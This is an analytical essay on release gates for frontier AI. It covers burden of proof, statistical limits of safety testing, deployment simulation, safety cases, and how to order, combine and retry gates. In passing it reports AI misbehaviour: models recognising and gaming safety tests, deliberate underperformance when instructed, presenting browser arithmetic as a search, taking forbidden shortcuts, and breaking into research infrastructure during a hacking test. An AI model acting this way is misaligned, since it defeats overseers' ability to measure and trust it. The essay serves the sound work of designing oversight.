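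It is reasonable to suspect that Amodei's proposed rules would favour Anthropic, which can pay for risk assessments, secure data centres and resident evaluators far more easily than a new company can. But several of his proposals are the opposite of what an industry trying to write its own rules would probably ask for. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

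A high computing threshold would also exempt most small developers, at least for a while. *Certified Safe* warns that the threshold may become outdated, because a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A regulator would then have to lower the threshold to avoid missing capable models, which would bring in more small firms. Subsidised testing for new entrants would help reduce the burden on those firms.

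Sacks's alternative leaves each developer to judge itself, which gives the large companies even more control. The more likely danger is regulatory capture, as at Boeing, where the regulator came to depend on the company it was supposed to check. Sexton worries that private auditors could approve systems without proper scrutiny because the developers would pay them. Funding the auditors through a levy on all developers would reduce that risk.

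### Who would do the testing?

CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton says is too small to assess models systematically. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. More money would help with salaries, but assessment methods are also missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques OpenAI's earlier legislative proposal. It finds that the proposal specifies how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depends.

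One reply is that the workload would be small, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas the FDA handles thousands of products. A few dozen good specialists could cover the most important launches. Licensed auditors could add to their number, as could evaluators inside the companies, who would have roughly an employee's access and would not have to learn each developer's systems from scratch before every launch.

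The FAA delegated for the same reason. Congress concluded from the 737 MAX crashes that the manufacturer's staff could check routine matters but that the regulator should keep the critical and unfamiliar ones. That division is harder to apply to AI, where very little is routine yet. For now, an agency could reasonably let a developer run the tests if government staff chose some of the tasks, repeated a sample of them and could see the raw results.

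### What about models from abroad and open weights?

Airbus needs the FAA's approval before an American airline can fly its aircraft, and foreign drug companies need the FDA's before selling their drugs in the United States. The same rule could apply to a Chinese developer that wanted to sell Americans access to a closed model. It would not work for published weights, which anyone can download. A regulator could forbid American companies to publish dangerous weights or to host foreign ones, but neither rule would stop a criminal with suitable hardware from running downloaded weights.

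Some people conclude that strict gates would only hold back American companies. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei disagrees, arguing that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees with him. Lifland thinks the lead is much too short, because making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

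Both could be right, because they address different dangers. A lead of a few months helps against cyberattacks. If open weights as capable as Tern appear six months after Tern is ready, refusing to release Tern delays attackers by six months at most. Defenders gain from that delay only if they can use Tern in the meantime to find and repair flaws, so locking the model away would waste most of that time. Six months may do very little to prevent loss of control of superintelligent systems, and no national gate can do much about a model that another country trains and uses itself.

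## What evidence should be enough to pass a gate?

A developer can make three different claims about a model: that it found no danger, that it ruled danger out, or that the model is safe enough with its safeguards. The first is the easiest to support. If Tern's developer spends a week trying to get Tern to break into a hardened network and fails, the developer can truthfully make that claim. To rule danger out, the developer must also show that its tests would have revealed the ability if Tern had it. The third claim allows that Tern may be dangerous and depends on Tern's refusals, monitors and access controls.

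It is easy to mistake the first claim for the second. OpenAI avoided this in August, when it acted on a finding that Astra "may have" critical cyber capabilities (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*).

### Who has to prove what

When a test is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Tern is released if critics have to show that it is dangerous, and delayed if the developer has to show that it is safe. Putting the burden on critics rewards poor testing, because a company that tests less carefully finds fewer problems. For severe harms, that is a strong reason to put the burden on the developer.

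A gatekeeper can require, for example, evidence that a particular harm will occur less often than a stated rate, under stated conditions of use and with a stated level of confidence. The rate can depend on how bad the harm is and whether anyone can undo it, since a company can correct a chatbot that gets train times wrong but cannot recall published weights. The usual objection to a strict rule is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model will never do harm, so the rule would hold back every model, including those that defenders need. This is a good argument against demanding absolute proof, but it doesn't rule out the narrower requirement.

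Different kinds of evidence support different claims.

| Evidence | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | A high score shows that an ability exists; a low one supports only "no danger found" | The model may be able to do more than the test drew out |
| Red teaming | How much skilled effort it takes to get past the safeguards | Depends on the team's skill and time |
| Human uplift trials | Whether a model helps people with a dangerous task, and by how much | Slow, usually small, and limited to harmless stand-in tasks |
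| Deployment simulation | How often fairly common kinds of misbehaviour will occur | Misses very rare failures and new kinds of use |
| Internal use | How the model behaves in real work | Staff are few and seldom malicious |
| Safety case | "Safe enough with these safeguards", for a stated use | Only as good as its evidence and reasoning |

A *human uplift trial* compares people who have the model with people who don't. Such a trial can fail to find a danger without ruling it out. Suppose 50 novices attempt a harmless laboratory-planning task with Tern's help and 50 others use only a search engine. The Tern group scores 4 points higher out of 100, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points lower to 14 points higher. The developer can say that it found no statistically significant uplift. But if it had decided beforehand that a 10-point gain would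 be worrying, it has not ruled out a gain that large. With 200 people in each group and the same average difference, the range would narrow to 1 point lower to 9 points higher, and the developer could rule out a worrying gain for people and tasks like these.

### Counting failures that never happened

The same problem arises when a developer tests for rare failures and sees none. If Tern fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

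To show that Tern fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Ten thousand would be far too few, because a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would still complete them all without a failure 37 per cent of the time. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

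Even after 30,000 clean trials, Tern could still fail once in 10,000 uses, which would mean 10,000 failures a day if people use it 100 million times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are deleted databases. To show that Tern would fail less than once a day, the developer would need about 300 million clean trials. For the worst harms, no feasible number of trials is enough, so the developer also needs a reason to think that a failure would not lead to disaster, such as Tern lacking the ability to cause one or a second barrier that would prevent it.

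The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader notices every failure, and real tests often break these assumptions. A tester who runs 300 prompts 100 times each may learn little about other situations, and 300 clean trials exclude only failure rates above 1 per cent. If the grader misses half of the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

The formula hardly applies to deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random, and once one of them finds a way past Tern's refusals, others can copy it. The effort a skilled team needed to get past them is more informative than the share of prompts that worked.

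### Why test prompts are not a sample of real use

The 3/n rule also requires trials that resemble how people will use the model, and most safety tests are not designed that way. Testers choose difficult or hostile prompts to find failures, and they tend to test for harms they have already thought of. A model that fails 8 per cent of such prompts might fail once in a thousand ordinary conversations or once in a million, and we cannot tell which from the test score alone.

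In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to estimate, before release, how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. The company takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying information, and picks user messages at random. It cuts each conversation off after the chosen message and has the candidate model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the new replies contain each kind of misbehaviour. Auditing software also searches for kinds nobody had thought to look for. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check its forecast.

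In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI tested forecasts of how often a model would misbehave after release. The test used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

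The method was also better than OpenAI's existing tests at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. Those tests, which OpenAI had been using for launch decisions, consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the method got the direction right 12 times and the existing tests 7 times, which is close to chance.

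The results look less impressive when compared with a simple forecast that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the actual rate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found no overall advantage in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The simulation did better where the rate had changed by at least half, giving the closer forecast in 8 of 11 such cases. A gatekeeper most needs to know about these large changes, but 11 cases is a small sample.

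The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. At 100 million replies a day, that would mean 35,200 cases instead of the predicted 1,700. Williams and colleagues attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and they had already changed the part they thought was mainly responsible. They calculated that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold in a perfectly faithful environment.

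OpenAI does not expect deployment simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that rate would still happen about 500 times daily. Old conversations also can't show what people will try once a model has new abilities. The study left out business customers, developers who use OpenAI's models through its API, and conversations with attached files.

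Agents are harder to simulate because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, using the original records and a copy of the code from the time. When the imitating model had these, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without them, the figure was 11.6 per cent. OpenAI later used replayed coding tasks as part of its case for releasing Astra.

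Outside evaluators can rarely do the same, because they generally cannot see private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time. An outsider could use such predictions to notice a large problem, but they would be weak grounds for overruling a company with better data.

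The method's greatest advantage for a gatekeeper may be that others can check its forecasts. A forecast of 2 failures per 100,000 replies can be proven wrong, unlike a promise of "sufficient" safeguards. If a developer's forecasts have been poor, a gatekeeper could ask for a wider safety margin next time.

### Why a low score may be too low

Deployment simulation estimates what a model will do in ordinary use, while a capability test is supposed to find the most it can do. A low score on a capability test may reflect the testers' limits more than the model's. Getting a model to show its full ability is called *elicitation*. A team with ten days and basic tools will probably elicit less from Tern than thousands of outsiders will over the following year, and better tools can raise Tern's ability even if nobody retrains it.

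The developer therefore needs a margin below the threshold. If better tools typically add 15 points to a hacking score within a year, a score 10 points below the threshold is not enough evidence that the model will stay below it. The size of the margin is a guess, but the developer can state it in advance and compare it with the gains users later achieve.

A benchmark can also be too easy. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) notes that scores on several familiar benchmarks are crowded near the top, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Companies also run the same benchmark in different versions or with different tools. If Tern and its successor both solve 98 per cent of the tasks, the developer can't conclude that the successor is no more dangerous, because the test leaves almost no room for a higher score. An easy test can show that a model has reached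 a lower threshold, but the developer would need a harder test to show that it hasn't reached the next one.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also work out that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. Often the test was recognisable from its format, such as an exam-style question.

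The ability to recognize tests has spread quickly. In June 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the research lab Neo Research had found it in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

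Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test did not change its behaviour significantly. Telling it what the test was for improved the results substantially if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them substantially if it was wrong. The models that most often guessed the wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

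On this evidence, a gate based on such tests would sometimes stop a model that behaves acceptably in practice. That is less dangerous than passing a model that behaves badly, but a developer can't count on the error being in that direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small and tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt also mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same change made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). The two studies may be compatible, since the added line hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence.

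Recent system cards acknowledge that models can recognise when they are being tested, but give readers little help in correcting for it. In June, Anthropic described test recognition in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized", so reading the model's written reasoning would miss some of it. It also reported that month that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, researchers used tools that inspect the model's internal activity and found that recognising a test had influenced a real choice in 43 per cent of the audit records, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5.

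The 43 per cent figure does not show whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. This seems a fair criticism. Suppose Tern behaves well in all of 1,000 test records, and recognition shaped its choices in 430 of them. If the developer discards those 430, the upper limit on the failure rate rises only from 0.3 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But the remaining 570 are those in which Tern did not act on a suspicion of being tested, and they may differ from real use in other ways. OpenAI made a partial check of this kind for Astra. Running the same test with the obvious clues removed would be more informative.

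Deliberate underperformance is a more serious threat to a capability gate. If a model can do badly on purpose without anyone noticing, a low score does not support even a cautious claim that danger has been ruled out. Astra underperformed undetected when OpenAI instructed it to try, and OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. No one has shown that Astra did so on its own initiative in a real capability test. Its very high hacking scores make deliberate underperformance unlikely in that area, but this is harder to rule out when a model scores just below a threshold.

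### Claim, argument and evidence

A developer with results from several imperfect tests needs a way to combine them into an argument for release. Engineers in other dangerous industries use a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind reviews before some launches. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Reports such as Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) and Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) brought it to frontier AI.

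In a safety case, the developer asks the gatekeeper to accept a *claim*, presents *evidence*, and gives an *argument* for why the evidence supports the claim. For Tern's release to twelve security firms, the main claim might be that six months of access will not noticeably increase the risk of a serious cyberattack. The developer could divide this claim into smaller ones.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
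|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot use Tern | Only named employees can log in, and the weights stay on the developer's servers | A security firm's attempt to break in |
| A dishonest employee would be caught in time | A serious attack takes hours, and monitors check the work every few minutes | Monitors caught all 200 attacks that testers staged |
| Tern will not attack anything on its own initiative | It can reach only systems that the customer has listed | Tests of the network barrier, and three months of internal use |

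A critic can now challenge specific claims. By the 3/n rule, detecting all 200 staged attacks shows only that monitors miss fewer than about 1.5 per cent of similar attacks. The developer also has to explain why a real criminal would behave like a tester. If it adds a thirteenth customer or a new tool, it can see which rows to recheck.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one published framework for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without arguing why the evidence was enough. The format looks more official, but the framework still treats a failure to find danger as proof that there is none.

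Feakins and colleagues' larger complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. They want a case that begins before training, includes choices about data and methods, and stays under review until the system is retired. Engineers likewise judge an aircraft safe because of design decisions made throughout its development, with tests as one check among many. A safety case written at the end to justify a decision can become what the field calls "paper safety", a document that exists to be approved.

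The scope of an AI safety case is also hard to define. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system, then argue that it is acceptably safe in a defined environment. They usually consider intended use and leave out attackers. A case for a public chatbot has to cover attackers too. Tern's boundary might include only the model, or also the monitors, the customers' tools and the staff who answer alerts. Too narrow a boundary leaves nobody responsible for some of the risks, while too wide a boundary makes the case depend on things the developer can't control.

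Anthropic has tried the method on real models, as Sam Bowman, one of its researchers, describes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. His team listed nine ways in which a misaligned model could cause serious harm and defended a few dozen small claims about its alignment and monitoring. For each of the nine, they wrote a couple of pages on why the evidence, taken together, indicated a low risk. Many small claims are easier to check than a single large one, but the reader still has to judge whether the list of nine is complete.

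Comparing a model with an earlier one makes the argument much shorter. In July 2026, Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low", partly because it showed no new worrying traits and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which had received the same rating. This argument depends on the earlier assessment being right, and any mistake in it carries over to the new one. In September, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "low" instead of "very low" because it was more uncertain after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which it had not taken into account in either July rating.

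### OpenAI's rules for continuing a training run

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 apply safety cases to training. OpenAI says the documentation it wants before a frontier run continues should ideally amount to a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It also acknowledges that such a case is hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of ability.

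*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜, describes documentation that covers how the company trains the model to be aligned, isolates it, and monitors the work. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk and any weaknesses they find in the case. The training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, read the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

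The case can also fail after reviewers accept it. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, training stops automatically. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check them.

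Several of these rules put the burden of proof on the developer more firmly than OpenAI's release process does. One unconvinced reviewer can stop a training run, whereas the Safety Advisory Group can only advise against a release. People who write safety cases often want approval, and the dissent report is a sensible way to counter that bias. It would be stronger if the dissenter came from outside the company, since a colleague may share the writers' assumptions and their interest in finishing on time. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and they don't specify how low the risk has to be.

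### Can anyone write a convincing case yet?

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. He says reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under strong pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". He adds that a rule that stops only dangerous releases would miss other risks, such as the theft of a company's research.

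He would rather slow AI development now, for instance by barring companies from using their newest models for AI research, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment. He accepts that safety cases could also err by holding development back for too long.

His objection about theft is a reason not to make safety cases the only check on AI development, and a company could avoid doing so by reviewing its security separately. His point about unprincipled judgement is harder to answer. If a model is well below every threshold, its developer can argue that it is incapable of serious harm, and a wide margin makes up for imperfect tests. But the case for a model like Astra has to rest on safeguards and alignment, where the measurements are weakest.

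A written case is still better than an unwritten judgement, because a dissenter can point to the step that fails. But that helps only if the gatekeeper is willing to refuse approval. If Westover is right about the most capable models, a gatekeeper who put the burden of proof on the developer would have to keep refusing until the science improved, however long that took and whatever the consequences of the delay.

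## How should the gates be ordered and combined?

When no single test can show that a model is safe, a developer can put several gates in a row and require the model to pass them all. How well this works depends on each gate's *miss rate*, the share of unsafe models it lets through, and its *false stop rate*, the share of safe models it holds back. Developers rarely publish either figure, so the rates, costs and times in the examples below are invented.

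Suppose each of three gates misses 20 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, an unsafe model passes all three with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent. A safe model passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the three gates together hold back 27 per cent of safe models. A fourth gate with the same error rates would let through only 0.16 per cent of unsafe models but hold back 34 per cent of safe ones. A company that keeps seeing safe models held back will be tempted to loosen the gates.

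### Gates that fail together

The figure of 0.8 per cent depends heavily on the gates' errors being independent. Suppose each gate still misses 20 per cent of unsafe models, but 10 per cent of unsafe models evade all three gates for one shared reason, such as recognising that they are in a test. Each gate then misses about 11 per cent of the other unsafe models. The joint miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³, or about 10 per cent, more than twelve times as high. Checking each gate separately would not reveal the difference.

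A weak fourth gate can help more than a strong one if it misses unsafe models for different reasons from the existing gates. A gate with the same weakness as the others would barely help, because it couldn't bring the joint miss rate below 10 per cent. One that missed half of all unsafe models, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the rate to 5 per cent.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten layers of protection that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and 10 per cent of the time if they are perfectly correlated. The paper also checks seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The cheapest techniques, including training on human feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable if models generalised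 from their alignment training in dangerous ways. These are theoretical judgements about training methods, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, so we can't infer from them how strongly real release gates are correlated.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a replication in which five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 48 versions that also had substantial failures in common. The paper also notes that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. Many safety tests now rely on AI graders. If a company uses one grader for its benchmark, red teaming and replayed tasks,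 the three gates share a source of error.

A developer can reduce the overlap by using evidence that would fail for different reasons. A model that recognises tests may distort the results of both a benchmark and a simulation, but recognising tests does not help it get through a network barrier. OpenAI's framework for regulators lists several sources of evidence besides model evaluations, including outside research, expert advice, experience with other deployed models and incident investigations.

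Developers could also measure how often the gates miss the same faults. *calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post, proposes training known faults into models and counting how many an evaluation catches. Suppose a company makes 50 faulty models and each of its three gates misses ten of them. If the gates are independent, probably none of the 50 will pass all three. If five do, the gates share a weakness. The method can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, and planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, so a good result would still somewhat overstate how well the gates work.

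### Which gate should come first?

If the gates are independent and a model must pass them all, their order doesn't change which models pass, but it does change the cost, because a model that fails early never reaches the later gates. According to *Sequential testing problem*, a mathematical review (Ünlüyurt, 2025), the expected cost is lowest when the gates run in increasing order of each gate's cost divided by its chance of stopping the model.

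Suppose one gate takes 10 days and stops half of all models, while another takes 2 days and stops 5 per cent. The longer gate should come first because it has the lower ratio of time to the fraction of models stopped, at 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 against 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40. The expected time is 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 days with the longer gate first and 2 + 0.95 × 10 = 11.5 days with the shorter gate first.

The rule works because any sequence that breaks it contains two neighbouring gates in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the average cost. Suppose neighbouring gates A and B cost *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ to run and have chances *q*ᴬ and *q*ᴮ of stopping a model. Running A first costs *c*ᴬ + (1 − *q*ᴬ)*c*ᴮ on average, and running B first costs *c*ᴮ + (1 − *q*ᴮ)*c*ᴬ. The first sum is smaller exactly when *c*ᴬ/*q*ᴬ is smaller than *c*ᴮ/*q*ᴮ.

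The rule minimises only the cost of testing. A gate's chance of stopping a model includes its false stops, so the rule tends to put a badly designed gate that rejects many safe models early. The order saves time only on models that fail, because a model that passes both gates takes 12 days either way. If the launch date matters more than the staff's time, the company can run both gates at once and finish in 10 days, but it then runs the second test even when the first would have stopped the model.

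Ünlüyurt reports that finding the order that takes the least time is NP-complete when the gates are not independent, so no known method stays fast as the number of gates grows. A company with five gates has only 120 possible orders and can compare them all. The harder task is estimating how often one gate stops models that have already passed another. If the 2-day gate stops only models that the 10-day gate would also stop, it adds no safety, and the company could drop it.

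### When safety decides the order

If a test is dangerous to run, a containment check has to come before it, whatever the check costs and even if it almost never stops a model. In one hacking test, for example, models broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Suppose the containment check takes 3 days and stops 2 per cent of models, and the hacking test is the 10-day gate that stops half. By the cost rule, the hacking test should come first, for an expected 11.5 days against 12.8. But if an uncontained test has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a breach that takes 1,000 days of staff time to repair, running it first adds 10 days to the expected total. The rule fails here because the expected time a test takes, including repairs, depends on its place in the sequence. A breach can also harm people outside the company, whose losses don't appear in the company's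 budget.

For the same reason, access to live systems should come after the tests that can be run without it, and irreversible steps such as publishing the weights should come last.

### Trying again after a failure

Developers usually change a model that fails and test it again. If an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once is 49 per cent in three attempts (1 − 0.8³) and 89 per cent in ten. Retries also make it less likely that a safe model is rejected, since one with a 10 per cent chance of failing each time will fail three times in a row only once in a thousand. To allow three attempts without raising the overall miss rate above 20 per cent, the developer would need a test that misses about 7 per cent of unsafe models per attempt.

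Drug manufacturers have the same problem when a batch fails a laboratory test. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) objects to "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until the batch passes and then ignoring the failures. The agency says a firm should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not adjust it once results come in. The firm can discard a failing result only if it finds a testing error that explains the result. Otherwise, it must report every result and consider them all when deciding whether to release the batch.

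The FDA also warns against averaging. If a drug must contain 90 to 110 per cent of the stated dose and three tests give 89, 90 and 91, the average passes, but the retests tend to confirm the original failure. AI testers could hide a failure the same way by averaging a bad week of red teaming with two good ones. They may also look for bugs in a test only when they dislike the result. If Tern's developer throws out a failure because of a faulty tool, it should check whether the same fault helped Tern pass other tests.

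Changing the model between attempts creates a different problem. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a developer with many training methods, 10 per cent of which produce an aligned model. The developer's test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones, so out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones would pass. If the developer discards every model that fails and starts again with another method, the first model to pass has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. The post assumes that a small change is enough to get a misaligned model through, so if the developer instead trains the model to pass the test, the chance is probably still about 10 per cent.

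Discarding failures is expensive, though, because only 18 of the 100 models pass. The developer would have to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes, and few companies could afford that with frontier models. A commenter on the post adds that the methods may succeed or fail together. If alignment is so hard that none of them works, every model that passes is misaligned, however many the developer discards. A second, independent test of equal accuracy would help much more in the original example, raising the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50 to 90 per cent.

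A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training already includes many imperfect signs of alignment, and that some tests are better used in training and others held in reserve. OpenAI built tests from its long-running model's failures and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use, which supports using some tests to improve a model. But a developer that uses a set of tests to improve a model needs a different set for the gate.

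A sensible retry rule therefore has a pass mark that stays fixed after the first result, a new sealed set of tests for each attempt, and a limit on attempts. The limit should cover every version descended from the same training run, since a developer could otherwise get more attempts by renaming the model. A developer that thinks the pass mark is wrong can change it for the next model.

### Passing every gate or scoring enough points

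When each criterion concerns a separate severe harm, the model should have to pass every one, because averaging the results lets strengths offset failures. Suppose the pass mark is 70 out of 100, and Tern scores 95 for refusing biological requests, 90 for protection against theft and 40 for staying within its instructions. Tern would pass with an average of 75, but its refusals wouldn't protect a customer whose database it deleted without asking.

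Offsetting makes more sense when several tests measure the same thing or several safeguards block the same harm. If only twelve vetted firms can use Tern, weak refusals matter less, because restricted access and refusals are meant to stop the same attackers. Three imperfect tests of one criterion can also work as a vote. The table compares this with other rules, using the same three gates as before.

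| Rule | Unsafe models let through | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one gate | 20% | 10% |
| Pass all three | 0.8% | 27% |
| Pass at least two of the three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Pass all three, with three attempts at each | 11.6% | 0.3% |
| Pass all three, when 10% of unsafe models evade every gate for one reason | 10.1% | 27% |

The first four rows assume independence. The two-out-of-three rule is better than a single gate on both counts, so it could suit a moderate harm that people can put right. But it lets through one unsafe model in ten, which is far too many for a severe harm. The retries in the fourth row make it slightly more lenient towards unsafe models than the two-out-of-three rule, even though the model has to pass every gate. In the last row, the developer gets all the false stops of three gates but little of the protection.

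### Who decides when testing stops?

The outcome also depends on who can end the testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for tests and an evaluator who approves or rejects its product. The company gains equally from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result and update the probability that the product is good. Testing ends when that probability rises high enough for approval or falls so low that the company gives up.

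Suppose the evaluator gains 1 from approving a safe model and loses 9 from approving an unsafe one. Approval breaks even when the model is 90 per cent likely to be safe, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9.

In the first arrangement, the company decides when to stop testing and can apply only once. It applies as soon as the probability that its model is safe reaches 90 per cent, because more testing would cost money and might lower that probability. If there were 180 models, half of them safe, with free tests and no penalty for waiting, the company would get all 90 safe models approved, along with 10 unsafe ones. The evaluator would gain 90 from the safe models and lose 90 from the unsafe ones, so it would do no better than if it had rejected every model without testing.

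In the second arrangement, the evaluator can always ask for more tests. It requires more than 90 per cent because it doesn't pay for the tests. The company knows that approval will take longer, so it gives up sooner on models with poor early results, including some that are safe. In the third, the evaluator commits to a pass mark before testing starts. It sets a lower mark than in the second arrangement, though never below 90 per cent, to encourage the company to keep testing. Both sides do at least as well as they would without the commitment.

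Wrong approvals are most common when the company decides when to stop testing, less common when the pass mark is set in advance, and least common when the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence. Wrong rejections follow the opposite order. If testing and delay cost nothing, a pass mark set in advance always leads to the right decision. But if either cost is high enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that letting the company decide when to stop gives the highest combined payoff for the company and the evaluator, because the evaluator ignores the company's testing costs and its gain from approval.

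This argument for self-regulation is weaker than it may seem. Even under company control, the model has a separate evaluator who can refuse a poor application, whereas at OpenAI the company's leadership decides on releases, subject to the board. The model's evaluator also sees every test result, which outside evaluators of AI often don't. The total includes harm to the public only if the evaluator counts it. If an unsafe release causes a loss of 999 instead of 9, the break-even point rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent.

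The model supports a pass mark set in advance by someone other than the developer for hacking, because tests are fairly quick and the possible harm is large. The case is less clear for alignment, because good tests are slow and a very strict evaluator might discourage companies from running them. The American government's 30-day review fits none of the three arrangements, because the time can run out regardless of the evidence.

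Henry and Ottaviani also discuss a result by the economist McClellan that an evaluator can do better still by lowering the pass mark after bad results, which keeps the company testing. In the model, the mark never falls below the break-even point. But in practice, a gatekeeper under pressure to approve could use the same reasoning to excuse lowering the mark by almost any amount, so a fixed mark seems safer for severe harms.

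Henry and Ottaviani find that a gatekeeper that takes the cost of testing into account should set the approval standard high enough to deter a company from testing an unpromising product. They compare this with the FDA's power to put human trials on hold. In 2013, the agency put 8.9 per cent of 1,410 applications on hold and later allowed half of those. An AI regulator could similarly use an early gate to prevent a training run if the developer has little prospect of making the resulting system safe.

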